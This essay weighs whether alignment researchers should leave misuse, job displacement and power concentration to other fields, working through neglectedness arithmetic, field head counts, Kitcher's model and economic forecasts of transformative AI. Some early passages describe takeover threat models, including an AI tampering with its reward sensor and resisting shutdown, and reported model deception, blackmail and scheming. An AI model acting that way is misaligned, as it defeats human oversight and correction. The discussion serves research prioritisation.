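# Should Alignment Researchers Leave Other AI Risks to Other Fields?

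## What is the argument for leaving other AI risks to other fields?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its technical work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to detect when they do not. People in the field disagree about which risks it should cover. AI could also put people out of work, help terrorists build weapons or give a small group control of a country, but economists, lawyers and security specialists were studying unemployment, terrorism and tyranny long before language models existed. One view is that alignment researchers should leave those problems to the people who already know them and concentrate on AI systems escaping human control, which no older discipline has taken up.

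The dispute mostly concerns AI more capable than today's. Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all of the work humans do, and so changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined it only by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines 50 million people appearing in a data center around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He then asks what a national security adviser should fear, and his answers include all four of the risks at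 issue here.

### The four risks

AI takeover means AI systems with unintended aims gaining control that humans cannot take back. Karnofsky illustrates how this might start using DeepMind's Atari program, which learned to choose whatever controller inputs raised the score. A much more capable system, acting outside a video game, could find that the surest way to get a high score is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, then stop anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem the designers set. The behavior might also not show until the system was sophisticated enough to succeed. Amodei does not think takeover is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considers it a real risk because developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme.

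Misuse is when an AI does what its user asks, but the user wants to cause harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky borrows a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which do-it-yourself biology tools are so good that anybody with basic training could kill millions of people.

Labor displacement is the loss of jobs or wages when AI does work that people were paid to do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted Amodei's forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. AI can displace workers without anyone intending harm. Automation has destroyed jobs before, such as those of weavers and buggy-whip makers, but workers could learn new trades when the change was slow enough. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, part of an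 AI safety FAQ, describes the fear that this time AI might take over most office work quickly and leave few replacement jobs.

Power concentration means a small group gaining unchecked political or economic power through AI. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers AI that packs hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months. A country that had such AI a few months before its rivals would in effect have technology centuries ahead of theirs, which he compares to the period when a few smallish European states took over much of the world. Amodei classes power concentration as a kind of misuse, because somebody intends it. One reason to treat it separately anyway is that the police and security services, which exist to stop terrorists, are of little help against a group that already controls them.

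### The argument, premise by premise

The case for specializing can be set out like this:

1. Other fields already work on misuse, labor displacement and power concentration.
2. Almost nobody outside alignment research works on AI takeover.
3. One more person does more good on a problem where few people work.
4. Alignment researchers' skills fit takeover better than they fit the other risks.
5. So alignment researchers should specialize in takeover and leave the rest to others.

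No published work appears to defend the whole argument. It combines claims that different people have made, often for other purposes and in a few cases while arguing for a quite different conclusion, so someone who makes one of these claims may not accept the others.

Premise 1, that other fields are already handling the remaining risks, has less explicit support than one might expect. Karnofsky came close to endorsing it in 2016, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably focus less on automation and inequality than on misuse or "accidents", the category in which he put AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He expected that job losses would tend to arrive gradually and do less extreme damage, and he considered them "somewhat less neglected". But he called the ranking tentative, gave neglect as only one of his reasons for it, and ranked only economic risks lower. By contrast, he wanted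 more institutions with policy expertise to work out how to keep people from misusing transformative AI, and he saw a gap there for a philanthropist to fill.

*AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can), argues more bluntly that regulating misuse is much like regulating any other technology, while regulating misaligned AI is outside anything a government would consider. Those claims are roughly premises 1 and 2. However, the post concludes that governments handle both risks poorly, which makes it awkward support for leaving misuse to them.

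The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein draws the boundary differently. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023), he sets aside the harms of present-day AI, such as biased or toxic output and addictive recommendations, because researchers already study them (though he thinks they need more resources). He focuses on future risks, including mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power, and believes that most of these get less work. He accepts the principle of working where others are not, but it leads him to risks that he would leave alone under premise 1.

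Premise 2, that almost nobody else works on takeover, was easier to assert a few years ago. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is now confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, and he adds that many of the other key risks get less attention. Neither figure shows whether outsiders have taken up the problem, but there is some evidence that they have not. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, an economist divides the subject into growth, labor-market disruption, and alignment and its risks, and admits to having little to say about alignment.

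Ananya Karanam of University College London describes a survey of AI researchers that partly supports this argument. About 3% of them raised existential risk, whereas nearly 25% of responses mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However, a group larger than the 3% worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI, and the responses don't show that researchers are working on the risks that worry them. Another forum post, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, gives a reason to expect outsiders to get involved eventually. It predicts that governments will regulate AI substantially by default, without a special push from the people who worried first.

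The argument depends on the total effort on takeover being low, no matter who supplies it. If alignment research has grown from hundreds of people to thousands, takeover could be less short of people than, say, power concentration, even if premise 2 is true.

Premise 3, that an extra person does more good where few people work, has the broadest backing. Karnofsky chose causes for Open Philanthropy by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists choosing a research topic, gives the usual rationale that a neglected cause may still offer easy gains. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), adds that some problems stay neglected because firms have comparatively weak commercial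 incentives to invest in safety and security, and that philanthropy can make up for what the market fails to provide. That reasoning applies to security as much as to alignment, so it also supports funding defenses against misuse. All these sources weigh neglect against a problem's size and difficulty, so the premise holds with other things equal, and how steeply a newcomer's value falls as a field fills up has to be calculated.

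Sohl-Dickstein again gives the clearest statement of premise 4, that alignment researchers' skills fit takeover best. Comparative advantage is one of his four criteria for choosing a risk to work on, along with probability, severity and the effect of one disaster on our ability to handle the next. Strictly, the person with a comparative advantage in a task is the one who gives up the least other valuable work by doing it, but Sohl-Dickstein uses the term more loosely, to ask what skills or resources give him unusual leverage. He suspects that misaligned superintelligence is popular in technical circles because it is the only AI risk that looks solvable by thinking hard and doing good research. He thinks the other risks are at least as much social and political as technical.

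The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related division in his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, splitting the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the talk that getting powerful AI systems to try to do what we want seemed to him to be the major technical problem for long-term safety. He thought coping with impacts would also need extra work, though perhaps not technical work.

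This supports the argument fairly well, but Sohl-Dickstein also suggests technical work on nearly all of the other risks, which he calls largely political. His suggestions include filters that strip manipulative subtext out of messages, safeguards built in throughout training so that models refuse to help with weapons, and privacy techniques that limit what anyone can extract from surveillance data. He also thinks a takeover by misaligned superintelligence has a low probability, though a potentially high severity. A reader could accept everything he says about skills and still conclude that a fair number of machine-learning researchers should work on misuse.

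*Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* comes closest to stating the argument's conclusion plainly in its answer on unemployment. It calls job loss a real concern but explains that its authors concentrate on something else, because a superintelligence able to outcompete many of us for work might also be able to kill us all. This argument rests on the severity of the risk and doesn't depend on whether economists study automation.

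The field also doesn't agree that takeover is the problem to specialize in. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common answer, which 7 of the 17 accepted to some degree and 2 explicitly disagreed with. Some stressed instability, extreme inequality or a collapse of institutions instead. The sample was small, and McLean picked it partly for diversity of opinion. It also included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organization whose views several respondents criticized. The interviews therefore show that experts disagree about takeover, but they can't establish how common each view is across the field.

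### Karnofsky's case for putting misalignment first

In his later writing, Karnofsky reaches a similar priority by a different route. His post on Cold Takes surveys the ways transformative AI could durably change the future. Besides misaligned AI, he lists power imbalances between countries or coalitions, and early applications of AI, since it may matter for a long time whether the first powerful systems are used for education or manipulative persuasion. He also lists new life forms, such as digital people, whose legal rights will have to be settled, including whether a digital voter who makes a billion copies of itself gets a vote for each copy. Finally, he includes policies and norms that might survive rapid change, and the speed of development itself.

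He nonetheless focuses most on misalignment, for three reasons. He thinks it is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it, and those steps are far from straightforward. He also sees significant hope of avoiding it, because the odds improve as more people understand the danger. Finally, he considers it underrated compared with the simpler and more exciting idea that the people one likes should build powerful AI before others do. He remarks in passing that the other issues seem irrelevant if AI defeats humanity.

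Part of his reasoning is that he finds it hard to name a goal for digital rights or early applications that he would expect to hold up in a radically different world. He is unconvinced even by the case for setting up a universal basic income now against future unemployment, because he has doubts about how large the unemployment will be and does not see why the policy should be easier to pass today than after the jobs have gone. He is more confident that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity, and good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions. But he does not know how to identify the good decision-makers, and he worries that trying to help one company or country win could backfire by provoking others to race.

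He says that a huge range of potential risks get too little attention from the world at large, and he wishes more thought were going into several of them. He never claims that other people have the remaining issues covered, so his case doesn't depend on premise 1, and evidence that economists or lawyers neglect transformative AI would not weaken it. His case is also more modest, because it describes only his own top priority, which he calls far from absolute, and he remains open to projects on any of the issues he lists.

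### The critics' reply

Critics of specialization answer that the older fields mostly study today's AI, and seldom the conditions under which these risks would become extreme. An economist who measures how chatbots change office workers' productivity is studying AI and labor, but may have nothing to offer on an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* says that many economists, and much of the political world, assume AI will mainly assist workers instead of replacing them (though it is equally critical of the view that human labor will become worthless). *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes a similar complaint about the AI companies, saying that they are actively working on alignment but, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic, ignore problems such as permanent mass unemployment. If that is right, the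 neglected problems may be the ones that alignment researchers propose to leave behind. This reply challenges premise 1, which has to hold for economics, law and policy, security, and the study of political power. Premise 2 matters here mainly for the total effort it implies, and premise 3 for how much of an advantage a small field gives a newcomer. Premise 4 depends on who else could do the missing work. The argument also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that a researcher can work on takeover separately from the other risks.

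## How does the number of people on a problem change the value of one more?

According to Premise 3, an extra person does more good where few people work, but we need to know how much more before this is much help in choosing between problems. The difference depends on how progress responds to effort. The usual assumption is that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, because the first people to arrive take the easy and promising projects and leave the harder ones. Going from 50 researchers to 100 would then achieve as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

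### The w/E rule

On this assumption, progress grows with the logarithm of effort. Let E be the number of people working on a problem and w its weight, which covers both how much the problem matters and how readily it yields to work. The value of everything those people achieve is

V = w × ln E

and one more person adds

w × ln(E + 1) − w × ln E = w × ln(1 + 1/E) ≈ w/E.

The approximation is off by about 0.05% for a field of 1,000 people and 1.4% for a field of 36, far less than the uncertainty in any head count. If two problems have equal weight, a newcomer does 20 times as much good on the one with 50 people as on the one with 1,000. A fixed group of people does the most good when it divides itself in proportion to the weights, because w/E is then the same everywhere and nobody could do more good by moving. A problem with three times the weight of another should therefore get three times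 as many people rather than everyone.

Effective altruists usually reach the same result through the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Karnofsky used to choose causes. It splits the value of an extra person into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

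Importance is how much good it does to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more person represents, which is 100/E for a field of E people. If returns are logarithmic, tractability doesn't depend on E, so it can be scored without knowing the size of the field. Otherwise tractability changes with E, and scoring the three factors separately can mislead.

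In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours compares work on risks from AI with work on global health. If the two problems were of similar scale, AI received 1% as many resources, and returns were logarithmic, extra work on AI would be about 100 times as effective on average. 80,000 Hours adjusts this figure upward for scale, because a 10% chance of everyone alive dying amounts to about 800 million deaths even before counting future generations, and downward because AI is harder to make progress on. If scale, neglectedness and solvability could each vary by a factor of 100, the good an extra person does could differ a millionfold between problems. 80,000 Hours thinks the real differences are smaller, partly because the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be less solvable, and partly because resources spent on one issue spill over to others.

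### New fields and minimum teams

The logarithm is a poor model of very small fields. As E approaches zero, w/E grows without limit, which would make a problem that nobody works on infinitely worth joining. But some problems have nobody on them because nobody has thought of anything useful to do. Unfortunately, the AI risks that look most neglected have only tens of people working on them, and the curve is least reliable at that size.

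Returns may even rise at first. Early entrants work out which questions are worth asking, found organizations and train the people who follow, which makes later entrants more productive. The philosopher William MacAskill considers this possibility in a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an October 2025 post on where the movement should go next. He suggests that returns for the movement as a whole might ideally follow an S-shaped curve, rising at first and eventually leveling off. On such a curve, w/E overstates how much the tenth person in a field can achieve by direct research, but it might still understate that person's total contribution if their work makes it easier for the next hundred to get started.

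David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sees this kind of contrast between two AI risks. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. He calls it "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than the risk of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. He also thinks takeover risk is still underfunded in absolute terms, which is compatible with other problems being more neglected.

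Some problems need a minimum number of people before anyone can make progress. If a project needs 50 people to work at all and has 36, a 37th adds nothing alone, but 14 people joining together would make the project workable. The minimum varies widely. A comment under Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people working on AI safety, gives rough comparisons that the commenter got from ChatGPT: the Apollo program took about 400,000 people and the Human Genome Project about 3,000 researchers, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. A field of 40 could be more than large enough for a problem like Newton's and far too small for one like Apollo, but w/E would be the same in both cases.

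### How many people work on each risk?

According to a guide from 80,000 Hours, around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (control means safeguards that prevent a disaster even if an AI is misaligned). For many other AI risks, including power concentration, the guide puts the number in the tens, although its footnote for that figure cites a book on the history of the world economy. The charity's earlier profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on existential risks from AI.

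The figure of 1,000 comes from McAleese, who estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical AI safety. He listed organizations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and guessed how many of their staff to include. Only a little over half of the 1,100 do technical research, and the rest work on policy, governance and advocacy. The non-technical count includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 20 at the campaign group Pause AI and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which is best known for criticizing big technology companies' power. It also includes 8 people at Forethought, a research group that MacAskill co-founded to study how to navigate a transition to superintelligent AI, and much of that work is outside alignment. Some of the 1,000 people "on alignment and control" are therefore working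 on the risks that supposedly have only tens of people.

Even the technical total includes about 20 people at AI security organizations, whose work may do more against misuse than against takeover. But the total probably leaves out many others. McAleese estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, while one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. Another noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for earlier years upward, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that he had added more organizations and had also switched to a simpler model, which assumes that each organization always had its present size. That assumption would inflate the earlier figures without showing that the present one is too low. He conceded that he might be missing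 many company staff who work on safety only some of the time.

The most recent and highest estimate comes from Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also for 80,000 Hours. She says 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organizations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. She estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Even that is about the size of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

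Qureshi's estimate is hard to reconcile with the older ones. If a few thousand people work on all the important risks and only 1,000 of them work on alignment and control, at least another thousand must work on the rest, which is too many for fields thought to have a few dozen people each. Perhaps those fields are larger than estimated, or perhaps the alignment figure is too low, as Todd seems to think when he speaks of thousands of people working on misalignment alone. The first possibility would be a reason for a newcomer to choose alignment, and the second would be a reason to choose another risk.

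The number of people also grows while a newcomer is training. McAleese found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, a student who needs three years to become useful would enter a field nearly 1.8 times as large as when he decided to join, and w/E would be more than 40% lower.

Counting papers instead of people can also mislead, because the mix of AI safety papers has changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks that mix from 2020 to 2025. Work on interpretability and understanding, which tries to explain how models function, fell from 55.9% of the total to 32.5%. The combined share of robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining chatbots. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems would do, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers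 are unstable. Much of the growth may therefore have gone into stopping users from misusing today's chatbots, which is useful but shouldn't all be counted as effort on takeover.

Spending shows a similar pattern, with even wider gaps. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion, on catastrophic pandemics at $10 billion and on climate change at $100 billion. These figures cover only government and grant funding, and those for AI and pandemics are upper estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists recent commitments to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and the UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems. Both are tiny beside the $1 billion for alignment and control. But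 the OpenAI Foundation also pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience. If a tenth of that went to resilience, it would exceed two years of the alignment and control spending that 80,000 Hours counts. These comparisons are very rough because pledges are not annual budgets.

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI and AI-enabled power concentration as nearly tied, although by its own numbers power concentration is far more neglected. If 50 people work on power concentration and 1,000 on alignment, the w/E rule gives a tie only if power concentration has a twentieth of the weight. Perhaps 80,000 Hours thinks power concentration matters less or is much harder to solve. It may also doubt that joining a field of 50 is 20 times as valuable as joining one of 1,000, which would be reasonable given how badly the logarithm fits new fields.

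### How much of a neighboring field counts?

These figures cover only people who have chosen to work on AI risk, but Premise 1 is about everyone else. Including everyone else can change E far more than any correction to McAleese's list.

How neglected pandemics look depends on which spending is counted, and any figure from $100 million to $130 billion is defensible. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spent about $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks. Most of it would not help against the worst case, a new engineered pandemic, because it pays for things like vaccines against known diseases or defenses against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by its relevance and arrived at $1–10 billion, or about 0.8–8% of the total. The efforts that seem most effective against the worst case probably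 get under $100 million, or less than 0.1%.

The same adjustment works for people. Suppose that *a* people are dedicated to a risk in the form it would take under transformative AI, and B people work in the adjacent field. Let θ be the share that carries over, the fraction of the field's existing work that would still apply if transformative AI arrived. The effort on the problem is then

E = a + θB.

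To see how much hangs on θ, take an illustrative case with 36 dedicated people, 50,000 in the adjacent field and 1,000 in alignment. If none of the field's work carries over, E is 36 and a newcomer does about 28 times as much good there as in alignment, assuming equal weights. If a tenth carries over, E is 5,036 and alignment is the better choice by a factor of five. The two are equally neglected when

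36 + 50,000θ = 1,000

which gives a θ of about 1.9%. If alignment has three times the weight, the other field has to be correspondingly emptier to compete. It breaks even at an E of 333, and θ is about 0.6%.

More generally, if alignment has k times the weight and A people work on it, the break-even is θ = (A/k − a)/B. The table shows the break-even for three sizes of the alignment field, which roughly match McAleese's count of technical researchers, the usual figure of 1,000, and one reading of "thousands".

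| Weight of alignment relative to the other risk | 600 in alignment | 1,000 in alignment | 3,000 in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 times | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 times | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the true θ is above the figure in the table, the newcomer should choose alignment, and if it is below, the other risk. With these numbers, premise 1 doesn't have to be true of most of the adjacent field. It would be enough if, say, one or two economists in a hundred were doing work that would still be useful after transformative AI arrives. The case for specializing could therefore hold even if critics are right that nearly all economists study today's AI. But the size of a field alone doesn't do much to support that case, because even a huge field can have a θ close to zero.

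The total is the same whether 2% of the people do work that carries over completely or everyone's work carries over by 2%, but one checks the two cases differently. In the first case, one can look for the 1,000 people by name and read their work. In the second, one has to judge how much each study of today's AI would still be worth, and reasonable people will give very different answers.

At a θ of 1.9%, one dedicated researcher contributes as much as about 52 people doing ordinary work in the adjacent field. This suggests that persuading a few established economists or lawyers to change topic could be worth more than recruiting many people to the field as it stands. But this assumes that their training is still useful on the new topic and that a person is equally good wherever he works. 80,000 Hours warns against the second assumption, because an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem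 can be better than a mediocre one on the most pressing problem.

If only the relevant part of economics counts, the same discount should apply to alignment, or alignment will look more crowded than it is. MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that some people in alignment work on matters specific to today's models, such as training them on human feedback. He regards aligning a superintelligence as the hard problem, since it might recognize every test and do the equivalent of millions of years of reasoning. Some alignment researchers had told him that colleagues who keep this larger problem in mind add much more value than those who treat safety as a job. If only half of existing alignment work would carry over to superintelligence, the number of people working on the problem falls from 1,000 to 500, and the break-even θ at equal weights drops from 1.9% to 0.9%.

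### MacAskill's opposite conclusion

MacAskill has used the same reasoning to argue against specializing. In January 2024 he announced that he would turn to the governance of explosive growth, a period in which AI compresses centuries of technological progress into months or years. He expected it to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, including what rights digital beings should have, who controls an automated military and how to govern new weapons of mass destruction. He compared it to 11th-century Europe going through the next thousand years of technological and intellectual change in a few years.

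He judged the governance of explosive growth to be about as important as alignment, not dramatically less tractable and much more neglected. He therefore thought that extra work on it would probably do even more good than the same amount of extra work on alignment. In the w/E rule, the two problems have similar weights, but E is much smaller for governance, though he gave no head counts. He also did not discuss how much existing work in law or political science might carry over, so he in effect set θ close to zero. He admitted that it was hard to know what good research on governance would look like, and the rule is least reliable in that situation.

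MacAskill has since developed the agenda and kept the same conclusion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Moorhouse argued that a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if the computing power used for AI stops growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, published that October, MacAskill wrote that an additional person is generally more valuable in areas such as AI welfare, AI-driven persuasion, human power concentration and space governance than in technical safety or safety-related governance. He added that AI safety has a strong pipeline of fellowships, while many of the other areas have almost none.

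This time he was more explicit about the limits, and said his biggest note of caution was that the neglected areas can absorb far fewer people than AI safety can, because they lack organizations and training programs. He expected that for a while some people would build these and do the groundwork, while most pursued other careers, hoping to switch later. The situation reminded him of AI takeover and biological risk around 2014. His advice to an individual therefore depends on more than how small E is. The few who can make a vague problem concrete might do more good in these areas than anywhere else, but a person who needs a job with a clear task may have to wait.

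MacAskill also concedes that his argument may seem very weak to somebody who considers AI takeover very probable, although he says that people with much higher estimates than his agree with him to varying degrees. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that the other challenges matter only if there is no takeover, that each kind of failure would be equally bad, and that the chance of mishandling the other challenges is 30%. If the chance of takeover is 60%, the chance of disaster from the other challenges is 12% (30% of the remaining 40%), so takeover has five times their weight if both problems are equally tractable. If the chance of takeover is 1%, the other challenges have about 30 times the weight of takeover. But if 1,000 people work on alignment and only 50 on the other challenges, the other challenges have four times as much weight per person (w/E) even when the chance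 of takeover is 60%.

His disagreement with the specializers is therefore less about the probability of takeover than it might appear. If only tens of people are doing relevant work on the other risks and a newcomer can do something useful about them, he is right unless takeover has something like 20 times the weight. But if several hundred economists, lawyers and political scientists are already doing work that applies to those risks, a fivefold difference in weight is enough to put alignment ahead.

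In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill still maintained that there are many things to get right besides alignment, "though that is very important". His examples of neglected work included AI welfare, preventing coups, and AI character, meaning the dispositions that companies train into their models. He said a handful of people at each company set these dispositions, and Google DeepMind reportedly has no dedicated team. A machine-learning researcher might well count AI character as alignment. If so, the E of alignment is an average over some crowded topics and some nearly empty ones, and a specialist could follow MacAskill's advice without leaving the field.

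### How should a community spread out?

The rule assumes that newcomers know how many people are already on each problem and care about the total good done. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher examined what happens when scientists have other motives. In his 1990 model of the division of cognitive labor, a community of scientists can use more than one method to work on a problem. A method is more likely to succeed when more people use it, but each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher asked how the community should divide itself to maximize the chance that somebody solves the problem, and whether individuals would choose that division on their own.

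Suppose 100 scientists can use method A or method B, at most one of which will work. With n people working on it, A has a success probability of 0.6 × n/(n + 10), and B has 0.3 × n/(n + 10). If every scientist picks the method more likely to work, all 100 use A and the chance of success is 55%. The best division puts about 60 on A and 40 on B, which raises the chance to 75.4%. The community should therefore have many people working on a method that they all consider less likely to work.

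Kitcher found that self-interest can help divide scientists between methods. If scientists want the credit for solving the problem, each compares the methods by their chance of success divided by the number of people who would be using them. In our example, the first person to leave A for B has a 2.7% chance of winning, compared with 0.5% for staying on A. Others follow until the chances are equal, with 70 people on A and 30 on B. The community's chance of success is then 75.0%, almost as high as with the best possible division.

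In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between methods for solving one problem. The argument for spreading out is even stronger for alignment and labor displacement, which are separate problems, because solving one would not remove the need to solve the other. But the model relies on two conditions that may not hold for AI risks.

The rewards must lead people toward the less crowded option. MacAskill thinks that for AI safety they now often do the opposite. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he estimates that a technical safety researcher at some employers could start on about $1 million a year including equity, in a high-status job with clever colleagues, while someone who goes into public campaigning earns much less and gets a lot more hate. If that is typical, people will keep joining the crowded field after w/E has fallen below what they could achieve elsewhere.

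People must also know who is working on what. Suppose each of the 100 scientists on method A believes that 60 people at another institute are already using B, when nobody is. Given that belief, each correctly calculates a 0.42% chance of winning by joining B, against 0.55% by staying. Everyone stays, and the chance of success remains at 55% instead of rising to 75%.

An alignment researcher who sees 50,000 economists and assumes they have labor displacement covered could be making this error, with a θ that is far too high. Economists could make the same error by assuming that extreme scenarios belong to AI safety researchers. Each group would then count the other in E and have a reason to stay away. The problem can go without anyone working on it for years, because both groups assume the other is working on it and don't check.

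Knowing that nobody is working on a problem may not be enough either. In what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one group takes on a task, but each would prefer that another group do it. Suppose doing the task would use up half of what a group gains from having it done. If the groups can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, two groups will leave the task undone 25% of the time in equilibrium, and four groups will leave it undone about 40% of the time. Because adding potential volunteers makes it less likely that anybody volunteers, a problem on the border of economics, law, security studies and computer science could be more likely to be neglected than one that plainly belongs to a single field.

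## Do economists study an economy with transformative AI?

Many economists study AI and work, but most of them study how AI is affecting jobs now. A smaller group has begun to model an economy in which AI can do nearly all paid work, and one of its members has since asked how much we should spend to prevent human extinction. Whether premise 1 holds for labor displacement depends on how large this group is and how much of other economists' work would apply to such an economy.

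### AI and jobs today

Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist now at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the existing research in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) and found a lot of data. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are typical of the economy, measure how AI changes people's productivity, and track which occupations and industries adopt it. They analyze chatbot conversations to see what work people use chatbots for, and look for changes in hiring and wages by occupation, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did in 2025. Since 2013, researchers have also created at least five indices of "exposure", which rate tasks or occupations by how much AI could affect them.

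Cunningham thinks theory has not kept up. He compares this to spending heavily on COVID samples without working out how epidemics develop and who is most susceptible. AI's capabilities and adoption are changing fast, so measurements go out of date quickly without a theory of where things are heading.

Some of this work would still be useful if transformative AI arrived. The people who track hiring by occupation would probably be the first to notice if wages began to fall in every occupation, and adoption data would help predict how fast a new system spreads. But most of what economists know about displaced workers comes from studying people who could look for another job, so it is much less informative about a world where AI can do the other job too.

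Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts of AI's effect on growth assume that AI will not get any better. In October 2025 he knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that included AGI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples over 15 years, while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines can do everything. The other comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI automates all work by 2034 and world output has by then grown tenfold. Wages rise dramatically at first and collapse some time after full automation.

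As a remedy, Cunningham suggests paying a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling. The literature must have been very small if student essays could noticeably enlarge it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Probably the best-known forecast with fixed capabilities is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which

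gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He takes both numbers from existing estimates of what AI can do and how much it helps. If AI lowers the cost of 5% of the economy's tasks by 12%, for example, productivity rises by only 0.6%, or 0.06% a year over a decade. Cunningham gives Acemoglu's actual forecast as the same 0.06% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 1% a year, nearly 17 times as much, and Cunningham thinks they too are extrapolating from existing capabilities. Economists therefore disagree widely even about the effects of the AI we already have.

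The formula is accurate only for small changes. If AI halved the cost of every task, the formula would give a gain of 50% (100% of tasks times a 50% saving). But the economy could then make twice as much with the same resources, which is a gain of 100%. With a cost saving of 90%, the formula gives a gain of 90%, but output could rise tenfold, a gain of 900%. So nobody can learn much about transformative AI by putting bigger numbers into Acemoglu's calculation. The formula also gives only the total gain, while the worry about labor displacement is mostly about who receives it.

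### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who has often written with Acemoglu, starts from the opposite assumption. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo supposes that AGI exists and asks what happens to wages in the long run. People can do many kinds of work, and computers can do each of them at a cost of α units of computing power ("compute") per unit of work. For any kind of work,

amount done = human labor + compute used ÷ α

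He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for everything, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit. An AI therapist might need an enormous amount of compute to make up for its lack of a human touch, but this just means α is large.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, and he suspects academic economists' work is too.

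Computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, their limited numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, and it would pay to move some compute there. Once this has happened, a worker is worth the compute he saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

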